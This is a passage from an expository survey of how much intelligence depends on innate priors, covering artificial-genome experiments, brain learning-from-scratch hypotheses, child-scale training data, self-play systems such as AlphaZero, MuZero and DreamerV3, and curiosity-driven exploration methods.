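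The calculation rules out a complete wiring list, but it leaves open how much the genome does specify. One per cent of the genome is 60 million bits, about a few thousand pages of text. That would be enough for a great many instincts, or for a very elaborate learning algorithm with no instincts.

### An artificial genome

In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (2024), Shuvaev, Lachi, Zador and colleagues tested whether a few rules could produce a network that works without further training. They used a small network as the genome. It took the labels of two neurons in a larger network and calculated how strongly to connect them. Repeating this for every pair set all the larger network's weights. The researchers trained the large network briefly, adjusted the small one to approximate the resulting weights, used the small one to rebuild the large one, and repeated the process.

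| Task | Compression | Score when rebuilt | Score after ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising handwritten digits | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Recognising handwritten digits | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Recognising objects in small photographs | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |

Guessing would score 10 per cent on each task. For the digits, the small network's 1,973 numbers replaced the large network's 636,010. In the video game *BeamRider*, initial performance stayed almost perfect at about 3,500-fold compression.

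The inherited structure gave the photograph network a head start but didn't make it learn faster. Its scores rose along the same curve as a random network's, starting from a later point. A network that inherited an ability to read digits was slightly slower than a random one at learning to recognise clothes. Inheriting from photographs, however, helped with house numbers as much as copying all the original weights would have.

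Other researchers have found the opposite combination. In *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics* (2025), evolved networks performed no better at first but then learned about ten times faster. *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) reports that compressed networks also coped better than directly trained ones as tasks became more complex. An inherited prior can therefore provide an ability, a readiness to learn, or both, and a test at birth would detect only the ability.

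These experiments show what a small genome could do, which may differ from what ours does. Shuvaev and colleagues point out that their method copies what a network has learned back into its genome, which biological evolution can't do. They also trained the genome on the same tasks they tested, so its success with digits is more like a spider's ability to build a web than a child's general competence.

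### Learning from scratch

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, holds nearly the opposite view of the human brain. In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain* (2026), he proposes that more than 90 per cent of the brain by volume starts out useless. This part includes the striatum, the cerebellum and the cortex, the brain's outer layer, which handles much of perception, planning and language. At first, the signals from these regions help the infant no more often than random signals would, and the regions become useful only through learning. The main exceptions are the brainstem and the hypothalamus, which work from birth. In mice, for example, a brainstem circuit that detects an approaching bird connects directly to one that makes the mouse run.

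Byrnes cites Blumberg and Adolph (2023), who conclude that the cortex doesn't control movements of the eyes, face, head or limbs at birth. Some of Spelke's evidence fits this well. Newborns perceive a partly hidden moving rod as a single object only when it moves in rapid jumps, and Spelke takes this as a sign of processing in the superior colliculus, part of the brainstem.

A second argument concerns random wiring. The human cerebellum has about 50 billion granule cells, tiny neurons that mix incoming signals, and the genome is too small to list their connections. In a similar structure in fruit flies, connections differ even between genetically identical animals. If chance determines which signals a cell mixes, the meaning of its output isn't fixed in advance, and the cells that receive it have to learn it.

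The hypothesis is difficult to refute from behaviour alone, because if a newborn can do something useful, the brainstem might be responsible or the cortex might have learned it in the womb. The recordings of newborns' responses to number count slightly against the hypothesis, since scalp electrodes mostly pick up activity in the cortex, but the cortex could be responding to a calculation done elsewhere. A better test would be to switch off an animal's cortex at birth and see which abilities remain. Byrnes says his confidence comes mainly from how many other facts the hypothesis has helped him explain, which is hard for anyone else to check.

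### Is the cortex interchangeable?

Jacob Cannell makes a similar proposal in *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* (2015). He thinks that all significant mental algorithms are learned, and that the innate parts are the machinery for learning and reward, a rough initial architecture and a small library of simple circuits. Cannell uses the limited size of the genome to argue for learning, whereas Zador uses it to argue about how innate abilities must be stored. Both uses are legitimate, so the size of the genome probably won't settle how much is innate.

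Cannell and Byrnes both rely on cortical uniformity, the hypothesis that every part of the cortex runs roughly the same algorithm. The best-known evidence is a 2000 experiment in which researchers redirected signals from ferrets' eyes to the part of the cortex that normally handles hearing. That area developed features typical of visual cortex, and the ferrets could use it to see, though not as well as with normal visual cortex. A less drastic example comes from blind people who find their way by clicking their tongues and listening to the echoes. Brain scans show that they process these echoes largely in cortex that sighted people use for vision.

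One objection is that regions of the cortex differ. Some have three layers of cells and others six or more, their cell types vary, and a map from 2016 distinguishes 180 areas. Byrnes accepts this but compares the differences to settings, such as the speed of learning, on a single algorithm. Another objection is that, as Zador notes, damage to a particular area leaves people permanently bad at recognising faces. If the cortex were fully interchangeable, a neighbouring area might be expected to take over, but perhaps it can't because it is already used for something else. Infants sometimes recover fully from brain damage, which suggests that regions are more interchangeable early in life.

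The ferrets' vision may have been poorer because the surgery was crude or because the region was less suited to images. Either way, the experiment is strong evidence that the genome doesn't fill the hearing region with fixed knowledge of sound, but it isn't evidence of a learner without inductive bias. Sights and sounds both contain patterns that recur and build up from smaller parts, and an algorithm that expects such patterns could work on either.

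### Knowledge, machinery and drives

In much of this dispute, the two sides are talking about different things. Byrnes says that learning from scratch is not the same as being a blank slate. If the cortex contained 50,000 wildly different innate learning algorithms, it would still learn from scratch in his sense as long as it knew nothing at first. Zador often describes inherited wiring as a scaffold. Young rats, for example, start forming a map of their surroundings the first time they leave the nest, but which places go on the map depends on where they explore. Byrnes could accept most of that example.

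In Marcus's formula, cognition = *f*(*a*, *r*, *k*, *e*), Byrnes and Cannell set innate knowledge *k*, but not the algorithms *a*, close to zero for most of the brain. They disagree with Spelke about whether an infant has knowledge of objects, places and people beyond a few simple circuits, and with Zador about how much of an animal's behaviour depends on what it inherits.

The formula omits drives, which are another kind of prior. A drive determines what an animal wants or attends to, but gives it no knowledge of how the world works. Byrnes imagines a bird that hatches able to judge a good song but with no idea how to sing one. It can learn by trial and error, keeping whatever sounds better to it. Most people would call the resulting song innate, although the bird learned all of it. Creative programs have the same division between a generator and a judge, but in the bird, evolution supplied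 the judge.

Drives also influence what an animal learns about. A baby who likes looking at faces will see a lot of them, and the genome needn't contain an accurate description of a face to produce this preference. A crude preference for three dark blobs in the positions of two eyes and a mouth would be enough. Specifying it would take very little information, yet it could shape years of experience. Engineers who tried to build a blank-slate learner by copying only the cortex would have a powerful learner with nothing in particular to learn, and they would still have to write a reward function.

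### Children's data, machines' priors

If children can learn from so little data because they inherit knowledge, a generic network trained on a child's data should do badly. Researchers have begun to test this prediction.

Vong and colleagues (2024), in *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, trained a network on 61 hours of video and accompanying speech from a camera that one child wore from time to time between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The recordings covered about 1 per cent of the child's waking life in that period. The network learned to match images with words that adults used at the same moment. Given a word such as "ball" and four images of the child's surroundings, it picked the right image 62 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. CLIP, a model trained on 400 million captioned images from the internet, scored 67 per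 cent on the same test.

Sixty-one hours is very little experience. Byrnes estimates that a three-month-old has already been awake for 4 million seconds, about eighteen times as long. But the test covered only 22 words, and the network's score fell to 35 per cent on clean pictures of objects it hadn't seen. People had also transcribed the speech into separate words, which is help a child doesn't get. The child also controlled where the camera pointed, so whatever made the child turn towards a toy just as a parent named it affected the training data. The network therefore benefited from the child's drives without having any of its own. The result is good evidence that a network can learn some common nouns without built-in knowledge of objects, but it provides no evidence about the rest of language.

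The BabyLM challenge, which began in 2023, tests how much a model can learn from a child-sized amount of text. Entrants must train on fewer than 10 million or fewer than 100 million words, whereas current commercial models use trillions (*A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*, 2026). The larger limit is roughly what a child hears by the early teens. One of the main tests presents pairs such as "the dogs bark" and "the dogs barks" and checks whether the model gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability. The leading entry in 2024, from Charpentier and Samuel's *GPT or BERT: why not both?*, was right about 81 per cent of the time under the smaller limit and 86 per cent under the larger. Individual people score about 89 per cent. On a test of basic knowledge about the world, however, the better version scored only 58 per cent, when guessing would score 50.

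More recent entries have mostly refined the training method. The 2025 winner on language tasks in the 10-million-word track learned by filling in hidden words and changed which words it hid during training, according to *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026). The 2026 challenge added a track for English, Dutch and Chinese, as Gul, Cotterell and colleagues (2026) announced in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*.

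These scores weaken the argument that children must be born with grammar because they hear too little language to learn it, at least for the constructions in the test. They don't show that children learn grammar this way, because the rules let a model go through its text ten times and set no limit on computing. Much of the text also differs from what children hear. *BabyBabelLM* (2025) reports that only 39 per cent of the original collections was developmentally plausible, and cites a study in which training on speech addressed to children didn't consistently improve grammar. The low score on world knowledge is probably more important for general AI, because a child of twelve knows a great deal about the world, most of it not from text.

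Newborn chicks allow a stricter comparison, since experimenters can control everything they see from hatching. In *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?* (2023), Pandey, Wood and Wood compared networks with chicks that had spent their first week in a chamber where they saw a single virtual object from a narrow range of angles. The chicks could then recognise the object from new angles. The researchers built a copy of the chamber in a video game engine and recorded about 80,000 images from the viewpoint of a simulated chick. They then trained networks, starting from random weights, to represent images similarly if they came close together in time. These networks also recognised the object from new angles, well above chance.

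So for this task, a week in a nearly empty room was enough for a fairly generic learner. But the researchers had to train a simple classifier on labelled images to read out which object a network was seeing, whereas the chicks needed no labels. The experiment also tested recognition after a week of practice, so it doesn't explain the abilities that Spelke describes in newly hatched chicks, such as keeping track of an object that has gone out of sight. And the chicks had a reason to recognise the object, because they hatch with a drive to stay close to the first conspicuous moving thing they see, which in nature is usually their mother.

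## How far have machines got without human data?

Some machines that started with random weights and no examples from people have become better than any person at a game. Board games suit this approach because a program can generate all its own experience by playing against itself. DeepMind's Go programs are the best-known examples, although the first one learned from people.

### Move 37

In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one. In the second game, AlphaGo played move 37 on the fifth line from the edge, which looked like a mistake to some professional commentators but turned out to be strong. The move is now a standard example of originality in a machine.

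AlphaGo was far from a blank slate when it played move 37. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues explain in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* that one of its two networks first learned to predict the moves of human experts and then improved through reinforcement learning. AlphaGo estimated the chance that a person would play move 37 at about one in 10,000. It could do so only because it had been trained on human games. It played the move anyway because its search of later positions favoured it. Move 37 is therefore good evidence that a system can depart from its human examples, but not that it could have learned to play that well without them.

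### How AlphaGo Zero teaches itself

AlphaGo Zero, from 2017, was trained without human games. Its single network takes a board position and produces a probability *p* for each of the 362 possible moves (361 points and a pass) and a value *v* between −1 and 1 that estimates who will win. The weights start out random, so these outputs are useless at first.

Before each move, the program explores possible continuations with a method called Monte Carlo tree search. It runs 1,600 simulations, each of which follows a line of play from the current position until it reaches a position that the search has not evaluated before. At every step of a simulation, the program takes the move with the highest total of

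*Q* + *c* × *p* × √(visits to all moves) ÷ (1 + visits to this move)

*Q* is the average value of the positions that earlier simulations reached through this move, and *c* is a constant. The second part is large for moves that the network rates highly but the search has rarely tried. It shrinks as the search tries a move more often, so the choice depends increasingly on *Q*. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it and the program updates the averages for the moves that led there.

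Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 60 per cent and move B 10 per cent. The early simulations mostly try A, but it leads to bad positions, so its average value falls and the search shifts to B, which gives better results. After 1,600 simulations, B has 1,200 visits, A has 200 and the other moves share the remaining 200. The program converts these counts into new probabilities, π, of 75 per cent for B and 12.5 per cent for A. Early in a game it picks its move at random according to π, which adds variety, and later it always plays the most visited move.

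The program plays both sides in this way until the game ends, and the rules determine the result *z*, which is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Training then adjusts the weights to reduce

(*z* − *v*)² − Σ π log *p* + a small penalty for large weights

The first term is the error in predicting the winner. The second term falls as the network's move probabilities approach those from the search, so in the example, training raises B's probability from 10 per cent towards 75. The next search then starts from better guesses and produces better results, which become the next training targets.

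The search partly gets around Turing's complaint that reward conveys very little information. A game of Go has only one result, but the search also produces a full set of move probabilities for every position in the game. The program produces these without a teacher, using a great deal of computation and the rules of Go, which let it work out exactly what each move leads to.

### Results in Go

After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee. A larger network trained for 40 days on 29 million games, then won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, a version that had first trained on human games and beaten top professionals 60–0 online.

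*AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017) attributes the program's strength to its being "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge". The best evidence for this comes from an identical network that Silver and colleagues trained on human games. That network started out stronger and predicted human moves better, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours. The match against Master is weaker evidence, because Master also used hand-designed features.

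AlphaGo Zero rediscovered several standard corner sequences that professionals use, but later played previously unknown variations more often than the standard ones. It was late to master "ladders", long capturing sequences that human beginners learn early.

AlphaGo Zero's 4.9 million games of self-play amount to more than fifty human lifetimes of practice, since someone who played five games a day for fifty years would play about 91,000. Self-play also needed a lot of hardware. The finished program ran on one machine with four tensor processing units (TPUs), Google's chips for neural networks, but an outside analysis, also titled *AlphaGo Zero*, estimates that generating the games in three days took about 2,000 TPUs.

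### One method, three games

Later in 2017, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues) introduced AlphaZero, which applied nearly the same method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well as Go. It used 5,000 TPUs to generate games and 64 newer ones to train the networks. The table gives the results of 100-game matches against the leading programs of the time.

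| Game | Self-play games | Training time | Opponent | Won | Drawn | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 44 million | 9 hours | Stockfish | 28 | 72 | 0 |
| Shogi | 24 million | 12 hours | Elmo | 90 | 2 | 8 |
| Go | 21 million | 34 hours | AlphaGo Zero (three-day version) | 60 | 0 | 40 |

Stockfish relied on decades of human chess expertise and examined 70 million positions a second. AlphaZero examined 80,000 a second, but its neural network directed the search towards promising positions.

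The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) calls it surprising that one architecture could play chess, shogi and Go, and credits AlphaZero as the first program that was both general and strong. "General" here describes the method. DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, so the chess network that beat Stockfish could not play Go.

### Marcus's objection

DeepMind described both programs as learning "tabula rasa". Marcus (2018) argued in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* that this was an overstatement, because DeepMind had supplied some algorithms, representations and knowledge, the three innate ingredients in his formula for cognition.

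Engineers built tree search into the programs instead of having them learn it, and also supplied the rules and the layout of the board. The networks were convolutional, meaning they applied the same pattern detectors everywhere on the board, so they could recognise a shape learned in one corner when it appeared in another. AlphaGo Zero also used the fact that a Go position is equivalent to its rotations and mirror images. AlphaZero did not, because chess lacks this symmetry, and Marcus presumes that people made that choice from their own knowledge of the games.

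Marcus considered DeepMind's earlier system for Atari video games much closer to a blank slate than AlphaGo Zero. It received only the pixels, the score and the possible joystick moves, and it had no tree search. He assumed that it could not have reached the top level in Go. If so, AlphaGo Zero owed part of its success to its extra built-in structure.

DeepMind's own papers list the rules and the grid-shaped network as domain knowledge. Tree search, which was also built in, contributed a great deal to AlphaGo Zero's strength. AlphaGo Zero scored 5,185 with search on the Elo scale, where a lead of 200 points means winning about 75 per cent of games. Its network scored 3,055 without search, slightly below the first published version of AlphaGo, even though the network had learned from the results of earlier searches.

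Other built-in knowledge of the games mattered less. AlphaZero beat the three-day AlphaGo Zero without using the symmetries of the Go board, although it had played four times as many games. When Silver and colleagues replaced AlphaZero's board-shaped representation of chess and shogi moves with a plain list, training was slightly slower but the final result was almost the same.

The label "tabula rasa" is therefore accurate only in that the programs used no human data. Marcus's point about breadth matters more than the dispute over the label. A person who knows Go can play on a smaller board, or try to lose on purpose, without relearning the game. Marcus expected AlphaZero to need retraining for either. He accepted that its methods might work for other two-player games in which nothing is hidden, but saw no reason to expect the same of tasks such as diplomacy, which requires understanding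 other people.

### Planning without the rules

MuZero removed one of the items on Marcus's list. AlphaZero's search used the rules to work out which position each move would produce. In MuZero, which Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, the search uses a learned substitute, made up of three functions:

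- *s* = *h*(recent positions or screens) turns what the program observes into a hidden state *s*, which is a large set of numbers.
- *r*, *s*′ = *g*(*s*, *a*) takes a hidden state and a possible action *a*, and predicts the immediate reward *r* and the next hidden state *s*′.
- *p*, *v* = *f*(*s*) gives move probabilities and a value, as in AlphaZero.

MuZero looks three moves ahead by applying *g* three times and then *f*. Training requires only that the hidden states lead to accurate predictions of rewards, values and move probabilities. They need not describe a board, so MuZero can plan an exchange of chess pieces without calculating where the pieces will stand.

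MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go. It also learned 57 Atari games, with a median score of 2,041 per cent on a scale where random play scores 0 and a human tester 100. This took 20 billion frames per game, or more than ten years of continuous play. A version designed to use less data reached 731 per cent with 200 million frames, or about 39 days of play.

The software around MuZero still enforced the rules of these games, although DeepMind's announcement, *MuZero* (2020), describes it as mastering them "without rules". According to lecture slides from Harvey Mudd College, the program receives the legal moves in the current position, whether the game is over, who has won and, in Atari, how many points it has just earned. MuZero also had tree search and a grid-shaped network built in.

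Marcus had predicted that a system able to handle both board games and Atari would probably need more built-in machinery than either of DeepMind's earlier systems. He was partly right, since MuZero has more machinery than the Atari system but needs less knowledge of the games than AlphaZero did. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the key difference between MuZero and AlphaZero is where the search model comes from.

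MuZero scored zero on the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which the human tester averaged 4,753 points. The player has to complete a long series of correct moves before earning anything. A learner that begins by acting at random almost never does so, which leaves it without a reward to learn from.

### Diamonds in Minecraft

*Minecraft* poses a similar problem in a much richer world. To get a diamond, a player has to collect wood, make a wooden pickaxe, use it to mine stone for a better one, mine and smelt iron for an even better one, and then find a diamond underground. Each new game has a different landscape.

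Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025) report in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* that DreamerV3 was the first algorithm to collect diamonds in Minecraft from scratch without human examples. It trains three networks together. A world model learns to predict what will happen after each action, an actor chooses actions, and a critic estimates how much reward will follow. The actor practises on 16-step sequences that the world model generates, so it can try many actions without carrying them out in the game.

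DreamerV3 used the same settings for more than 150 tasks, including playing Atari games, navigating mazes and controlling simulated robots. Each agent trained on a single graphics processor, a tiny fraction of AlphaZero's hardware. In an earlier version of the work, *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), the rival algorithms progressed no further in Minecraft than making an iron pickaxe, and only Dreamer found diamonds.

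Dreamer was allowed 100 million training steps in *Minecraft*, or about 58 days of play at the game's normal speed. Scientific American (2025) reports that it needed about nine days of continuous play to find its first diamond, whereas expert players take 20 to 30 minutes. That comparison is unfair to Dreamer because the experts had already learned the game, and even a human novice already knows what trees and tools are for.

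The researchers also made the task easier. Blocks broke faster than in the ordinary game, and the agent could craft an item with a single command. More importantly, it received a reward the first time it obtained each of twelve items on the way to a diamond, such as a log or a furnace. The agent did learn without human data, since nobody scheduled its lessons or demonstrated anything, but the rewards marked out a route that people already knew. With a reward only for the diamond, Dreamer would have faced the same difficulty as MuZero in *Montezuma's Revenge*.

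Its successor, Dreamer 4, did not start from a blank slate. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) describes how it learned from recordings of paid human players and practised only inside its world model. This is a sensible trade-off for robots, which can break things when they practise in the real world.

### A learning rule found by machine

In all these systems, people designed the learning rule, the procedure that turns experience into changes in the weights. *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Farquhar and colleagues, 2025) describes a rule that a machine found instead. Lehman (2025) notes in a commentary that designing such algorithms had mainly been work for human programmers.

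Their method has two loops. In the inner loop, many agents play games and update their weights using the current learning rule. This rule is a neural network that receives an agent's actions, predictions and rewards, and outputs targets for the agent to move towards. The outer loop adjusts the rule so that agents trained with it earn more reward. The agents also produce some predictions with no assigned meaning. Under the finished rule, these predictions carried information about coming events, such as large rewards.

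According to the summary *Paper Notes* (2026), Disco57, the rule discovered on Atari games, scored 13.86 on those games and outperformed the rules that people had designed. The score is an average that leaves out the best and worst quarters of the results, on a scale where random play scores 0 and a human tester scores 1. The rule also worked in games not used to discover it, such as *NetHack*. A second rule, discovered on a more varied set of games, was stronger.

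The two loops resemble evolution and an animal's own learning in Zador's account. An agent that uses Disco57 in a new game starts with random weights, but it inherits a rule shaped by the experience of many earlier agents. The agent therefore still has an inductive bias, though one that comes largely from data rather than from an engineer's judgement. People also designed the outer loop and chose the games.

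### What "zero" means for a language model

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a language model whose name recalls AlphaGo Zero. Developers often teach a model to reason by first showing it many worked solutions. DeepSeek skipped that stage and used reinforcement learning on problems, mostly in mathematics and programming, whose answers a program could check.

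The method compares several attempts at the same problem. Each attempt gets a score of

(its reward − the group's average reward) ÷ the standard deviation of the group's rewards

and training makes attempts with positive scores more likely. If 4 out of 16 attempts are correct and earn a reward of 1, each correct attempt scores 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. DeepSeek reported that the model's success rate on AIME 2024, a hard American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 71.0 per cent. Its reasoning grew longer and it began to recheck its own steps, although it also mixed languages and was hard to read.

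If all 16 attempts fail, they get the same reward and the model learns nothing from the problem. A language model with random weights would produce gibberish, so in practice it would fail every time. R1-Zero could improve only because its base model had already been pretrained on trillions of words, many of them written by people explaining how to solve problems. Go does not have this difficulty, because one player wins even when both play at random.

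R1-Zero is closer to the original AlphaGo than to AlphaGo Zero, because it learned first from human data and then by trial and error. The same is true of Absolute Zero, a later system that writes its own practice problems.

### Blankness and breadth

The small networks that Vakde and Faisal described learned to solve ARC puzzles starting from random weights. They are closer to a blank slate than most systems of 2026, but they solve only one kind of puzzle. David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo Zero, has founded a company, Ineffable Intelligence, to pursue something much broader without human data.

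The table shows how the main systems rate on the three kinds of blankness. The last column describes what a single trained system can do, not the range of tasks its training method works on.

| System | Blank in human data? | Blank in domain knowledge? | Blank in inductive bias? | Breadth of one trained system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | No | No: rules and hand-designed features | No | Go |
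| AlphaGo Zero | Yes | No: rules and symmetries | No | Go |
| AlphaZero | Yes | No: rules | No | One board game |
| MuZero | Yes | Mostly: told legal moves and results | No | One board or video game |
| DreamerV3 in *Minecraft* | Yes | Partly: rewards mark the route | No | One goal in a varied world |
| Agent using Disco57 | Yes | Mostly: told the score | No: inherits a rule from other games | One game |
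| ARC networks trained from scratch | No: puzzles written by people | Partly | No | One kind of puzzle |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | No: pretrained on human text | Partly: checkable problems chosen by people | No | Many tasks in text |
| GPT-6 Astra | No: pretrained on human text | Partly: tasks chosen by developers | No | Very broad |

All of the systems have some inductive bias built in. Those that used no human data each mastered a single game or goal, while the two broad systems learned from an enormous amount of human text. AlphaZero, MuZero and DreamerV3 have general training methods, but training has to start again for each new task.

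This pattern doesn't prove that breadth requires human text. Games provide a clear reward and almost unlimited practice, and nobody has built an equivalent for nursing or contract law. Companies have also spent far more on training language models than on training agents from scratch, which may explain some of the difference in breadth.

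## How can a learner choose what to learn?

MuZero failed at *Montezuma's Revenge* for lack of early rewards, and DreamerV3 found diamonds in *Minecraft* with the help of rewards that people had set for intermediate steps. A learner that directs itself needs something to aim for when nobody has supplied such rewards. The usual solution is intrinsic motivation, a reward that the learner produces internally and adds to any reward from the environment. An engineer still writes the rule for this reward, but the same rule can apply in every environment.

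### Reward for surprise

In 1991 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed rewarding an agent for the errors in its own predictions. The agent learns to predict what it will observe after each action, and a wrong prediction earns more than a right one. Predictions improve with practice, so familiar places stop paying and the agent moves on. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, used this version:

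reward = (η ÷ 2) × ‖predicted φ(*s*′) − actual φ(*s*′)‖²

Here *s*′ is the next observation, φ is a network that summarises it as a list of numbers, the double bars denote the distance between the two lists, and η is a constant.

The best-known failure of rewarding an agent for its prediction errors is the noisy-television problem. Suppose an agent explores a building with 20 rooms and predicts raw pixels. The first visit to a room gives a reward of 1, and each later visit gives half as much as the one before, so the total can never exceed 2 for a room or 40 for the building. A television in the lobby shows static, in which every pixel is black (0) or white (1) at random. The best possible prediction is 0.5 for each pixel, which has an average squared error of 0.25, so the television gives a reward of 0.25 at every step, indefinitely. That is more than any room gives from its fourth visit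 onward, and 160 steps of static give as much reward as all the rooms ever could, so an agent that maximises this reward ends up watching the television.

Pathak and colleagues tried to remove the distraction by changing φ. They trained it together with a second network that predicts an action from the summaries before and after it. Leaves moving in the wind don't help with this prediction, so φ isn't trained to record them. With no reward except curiosity, their agent got through a significant part of the first level of *Super Mario Bros.*, and what it learned there helped it explore later levels faster.

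In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents using only curiosity in 54 environments, mostly Atari games. The agents never saw the score during training, yet those using Pathak's kind of summary outscored random play in 75 per cent of the Atari games. In *Breakout*, where a ball knocks out bricks, the pattern of bricks gets more complicated the longer the agent survives, and losing returns it to a wall it can already predict. The researchers suggest that curiosity works well in games because designers are good at leading players from one interesting thing to the next. If so, the agents were following the designers' curriculum, and there may be no equivalent in settings such as a warehouse or a forest.

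The same study found a case where Pathak's fix fails. If the agent holds the remote control, the picture depends on its actions, so φ has to record the picture. The agent can then reward itself by changing channels.

### A meaningless puzzle that works

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, stopped asking the agent to predict the future. Their method uses two networks that both look at the current screen *x*. The target network has random weights that never change. The predictor network trains on the screens the agent has visited and tries to reproduce the target's output:

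reward = ‖predictor(*x*) − target(*x*)‖²

The target's output is arbitrary, but it is always the same for a given screen, so the error falls as similar screens become familiar. An agent that had to predict coin tosses would be wrong half the time forever, but one that only has to recognise heads and tails soon gets almost no reward from either. Static is harder because the picture never repeats, so the reward fades only as far as the predictor can generalise from one picture to the next.

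The table gives mean scores in *Montezuma's Revenge*. The agents with a curiosity bonus also received the game's own points.

| Player | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Agent with a bonus for errors in predicting what comes next | 400 |
| Agent with no bonus | 2,497 |
| Best earlier agent without demonstrations or inside information | 3,700 |
| Average person | 4,753 |
| Agent with random network distillation | 8,152 |

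The agent that scored 400 had got stuck walking back and forth between two rooms, an example of the noisy-television problem. The software sometimes repeated the previous action at random, so it was impossible to predict which room the agent would be in after a step near a doorway.

The best version of the new method often found 22 of the 24 rooms on the first level, but it rarely finished the level. The last room is behind two locked doors. The level has four keys and six doors, and each key works only once, so a player has to save two keys by leaving two easier doors shut. Opening a door gives an immediate reward, and the bonus for novelty was too small to make waiting worthwhile. Burda and colleagues conclude that their method handles short-term exploration but not plans that depend on decisions made far apart in time. Most runs used about 2 billion frames, or more than a year of continuous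 play.

Once the agents had collected the points they could reliably get, they also tended to jump back and forth over a moving skull or step between laser gates. Burda and colleagues suspect that dangerous situations stayed novel because the agents seldom survived them for long. A robot with the same reward might also be drawn to hazards, such as the edge of a staircase.

### Reward for progress

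Schmidhuber also proposed, in the same year, rewarding improvement in prediction instead of error. A simple version is

reward = average error over an earlier period − average error over the latest period

Static now gives a reward of 0.25 − 0.25 = 0. A familiar room also gives no reward, because the learner's error there is already near zero and can't fall further, and neither does a subject far beyond the learner, because the error stays high. The learner is rewarded only for what it is currently getting better at, which is roughly what a good teacher would choose.

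Pierre-Yves Oudeyer, Frédéric Kaplan and Verena Hafner tried this on a robot dog in *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development* (2007). They put the robot on a baby's play mat with one toy it could bite and another it could hit. Its software divided the robot's experience into regions, kept a separate record of errors for each, and favoured actions from the region where errors were falling fastest. Without a preset schedule, the robot began with random movements, then concentrated on one activity at a time, and eventually directed its biting and hitting mostly at the toys that responded to them.

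But progress is hard to measure. Suppose individual errors vary by about 0.1 and the learner's true improvement between periods is 0.01. With ten measurements in each period, chance alone shifts the difference by about 0.045, which is enough to hide the improvement. Reducing the noise to half the improvement takes about 800 measurements per period for every activity the learner might choose. Pathak and colleagues wrote in 2017 that they knew of no computationally feasible way to measure learning progress in environments as complex as theirs, and Burda and colleagues found existing approaches hard to scale.

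Even a perfect measurement would leave out usefulness. A learner could make steady progress for years by memorising a telephone directory.

### Goals and obstacle courses

Curiosity tells an agent where to look but gives it nothing to accomplish. Colas and colleagues (2022), in *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, survey agents that set themselves goals. They define a goal as a pair

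*g* = (*z*, *R*)

where *z* describes the goal and *R* is a function that checks whether the agent has achieved it. For a robot in a kitchen, *z* might be a position on the table and *R* might pay 1 when the cup is within a centimetre of it. The agent learns a single policy that takes both the situation and the goal as input, so practice on one goal can help with others. Failures are useful too. If the robot aims for the left edge and the cup ends up in the middle, it can store the attempt as a success at putting the cup in the middle.

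An agent can pick the goals on which it is improving fastest, or those it achieves about half the time. Either way, it chooses from a space of possible goals. If people define a robot's space as positions on a table, it will never set itself the goal of making tea. Some systems get a much larger space by learning it from data or describing goals in language, but the language usually comes from people.

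Another approach is to generate the environment along with the learner. The Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer, or POET, which Rui Wang, Joel Lehman and colleagues introduced in 2019, trains simulated two-legged walkers on obstacle courses. It copies an existing course, changes the copy at random, and discards it if it is too easy or too hard for the current walkers. It gives priority to the remaining courses that are unlike earlier ones. Each course has its own walker, but POET regularly tries walkers on one another's courses and keeps whichever does best on each.

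Moving a walker between courses can help it learn a skill that it would not learn on one course alone. One walker had learned to shuffle across flat ground on its knee, and further practice only made it shuffle better. POET moved a copy to a course with stumps, where it had to stand up, and then moved the upright version back to flat ground, where it beat the original. Walkers that trained directly on the hardest courses failed to master them. But POET's courses contain only a few kinds of obstacle, such as gaps, stumps and rough ground, so it eventually runs out of new kinds of course to build.

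### What "open-ended" means

Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, define an open-ended system as one whose products are both novel and learnable to an observer. Let error(*t*, *T*) be the observer's error in predicting product number *T* after studying the first *t*. The two conditions are

novelty: for any *T*, some later product *T*′ has error(*t*, *T*′) > error(*t*, *T*)

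learnability: error(*t*′, *T*) < error(*t*, *T*) whenever *t* < *t*′ < *T*

A critic who has heard ten pieces by an inventive composer might predict the twentieth with an error of 0.5 and the fortieth with an error of 0.8, so the music gets harder to predict further ahead. After thirty pieces, the critic's error on the fortieth is only 0.4, so studying the earlier work helps. Static meets neither condition, because the error is 0.25 however much the observer has watched and however far ahead the prediction is.

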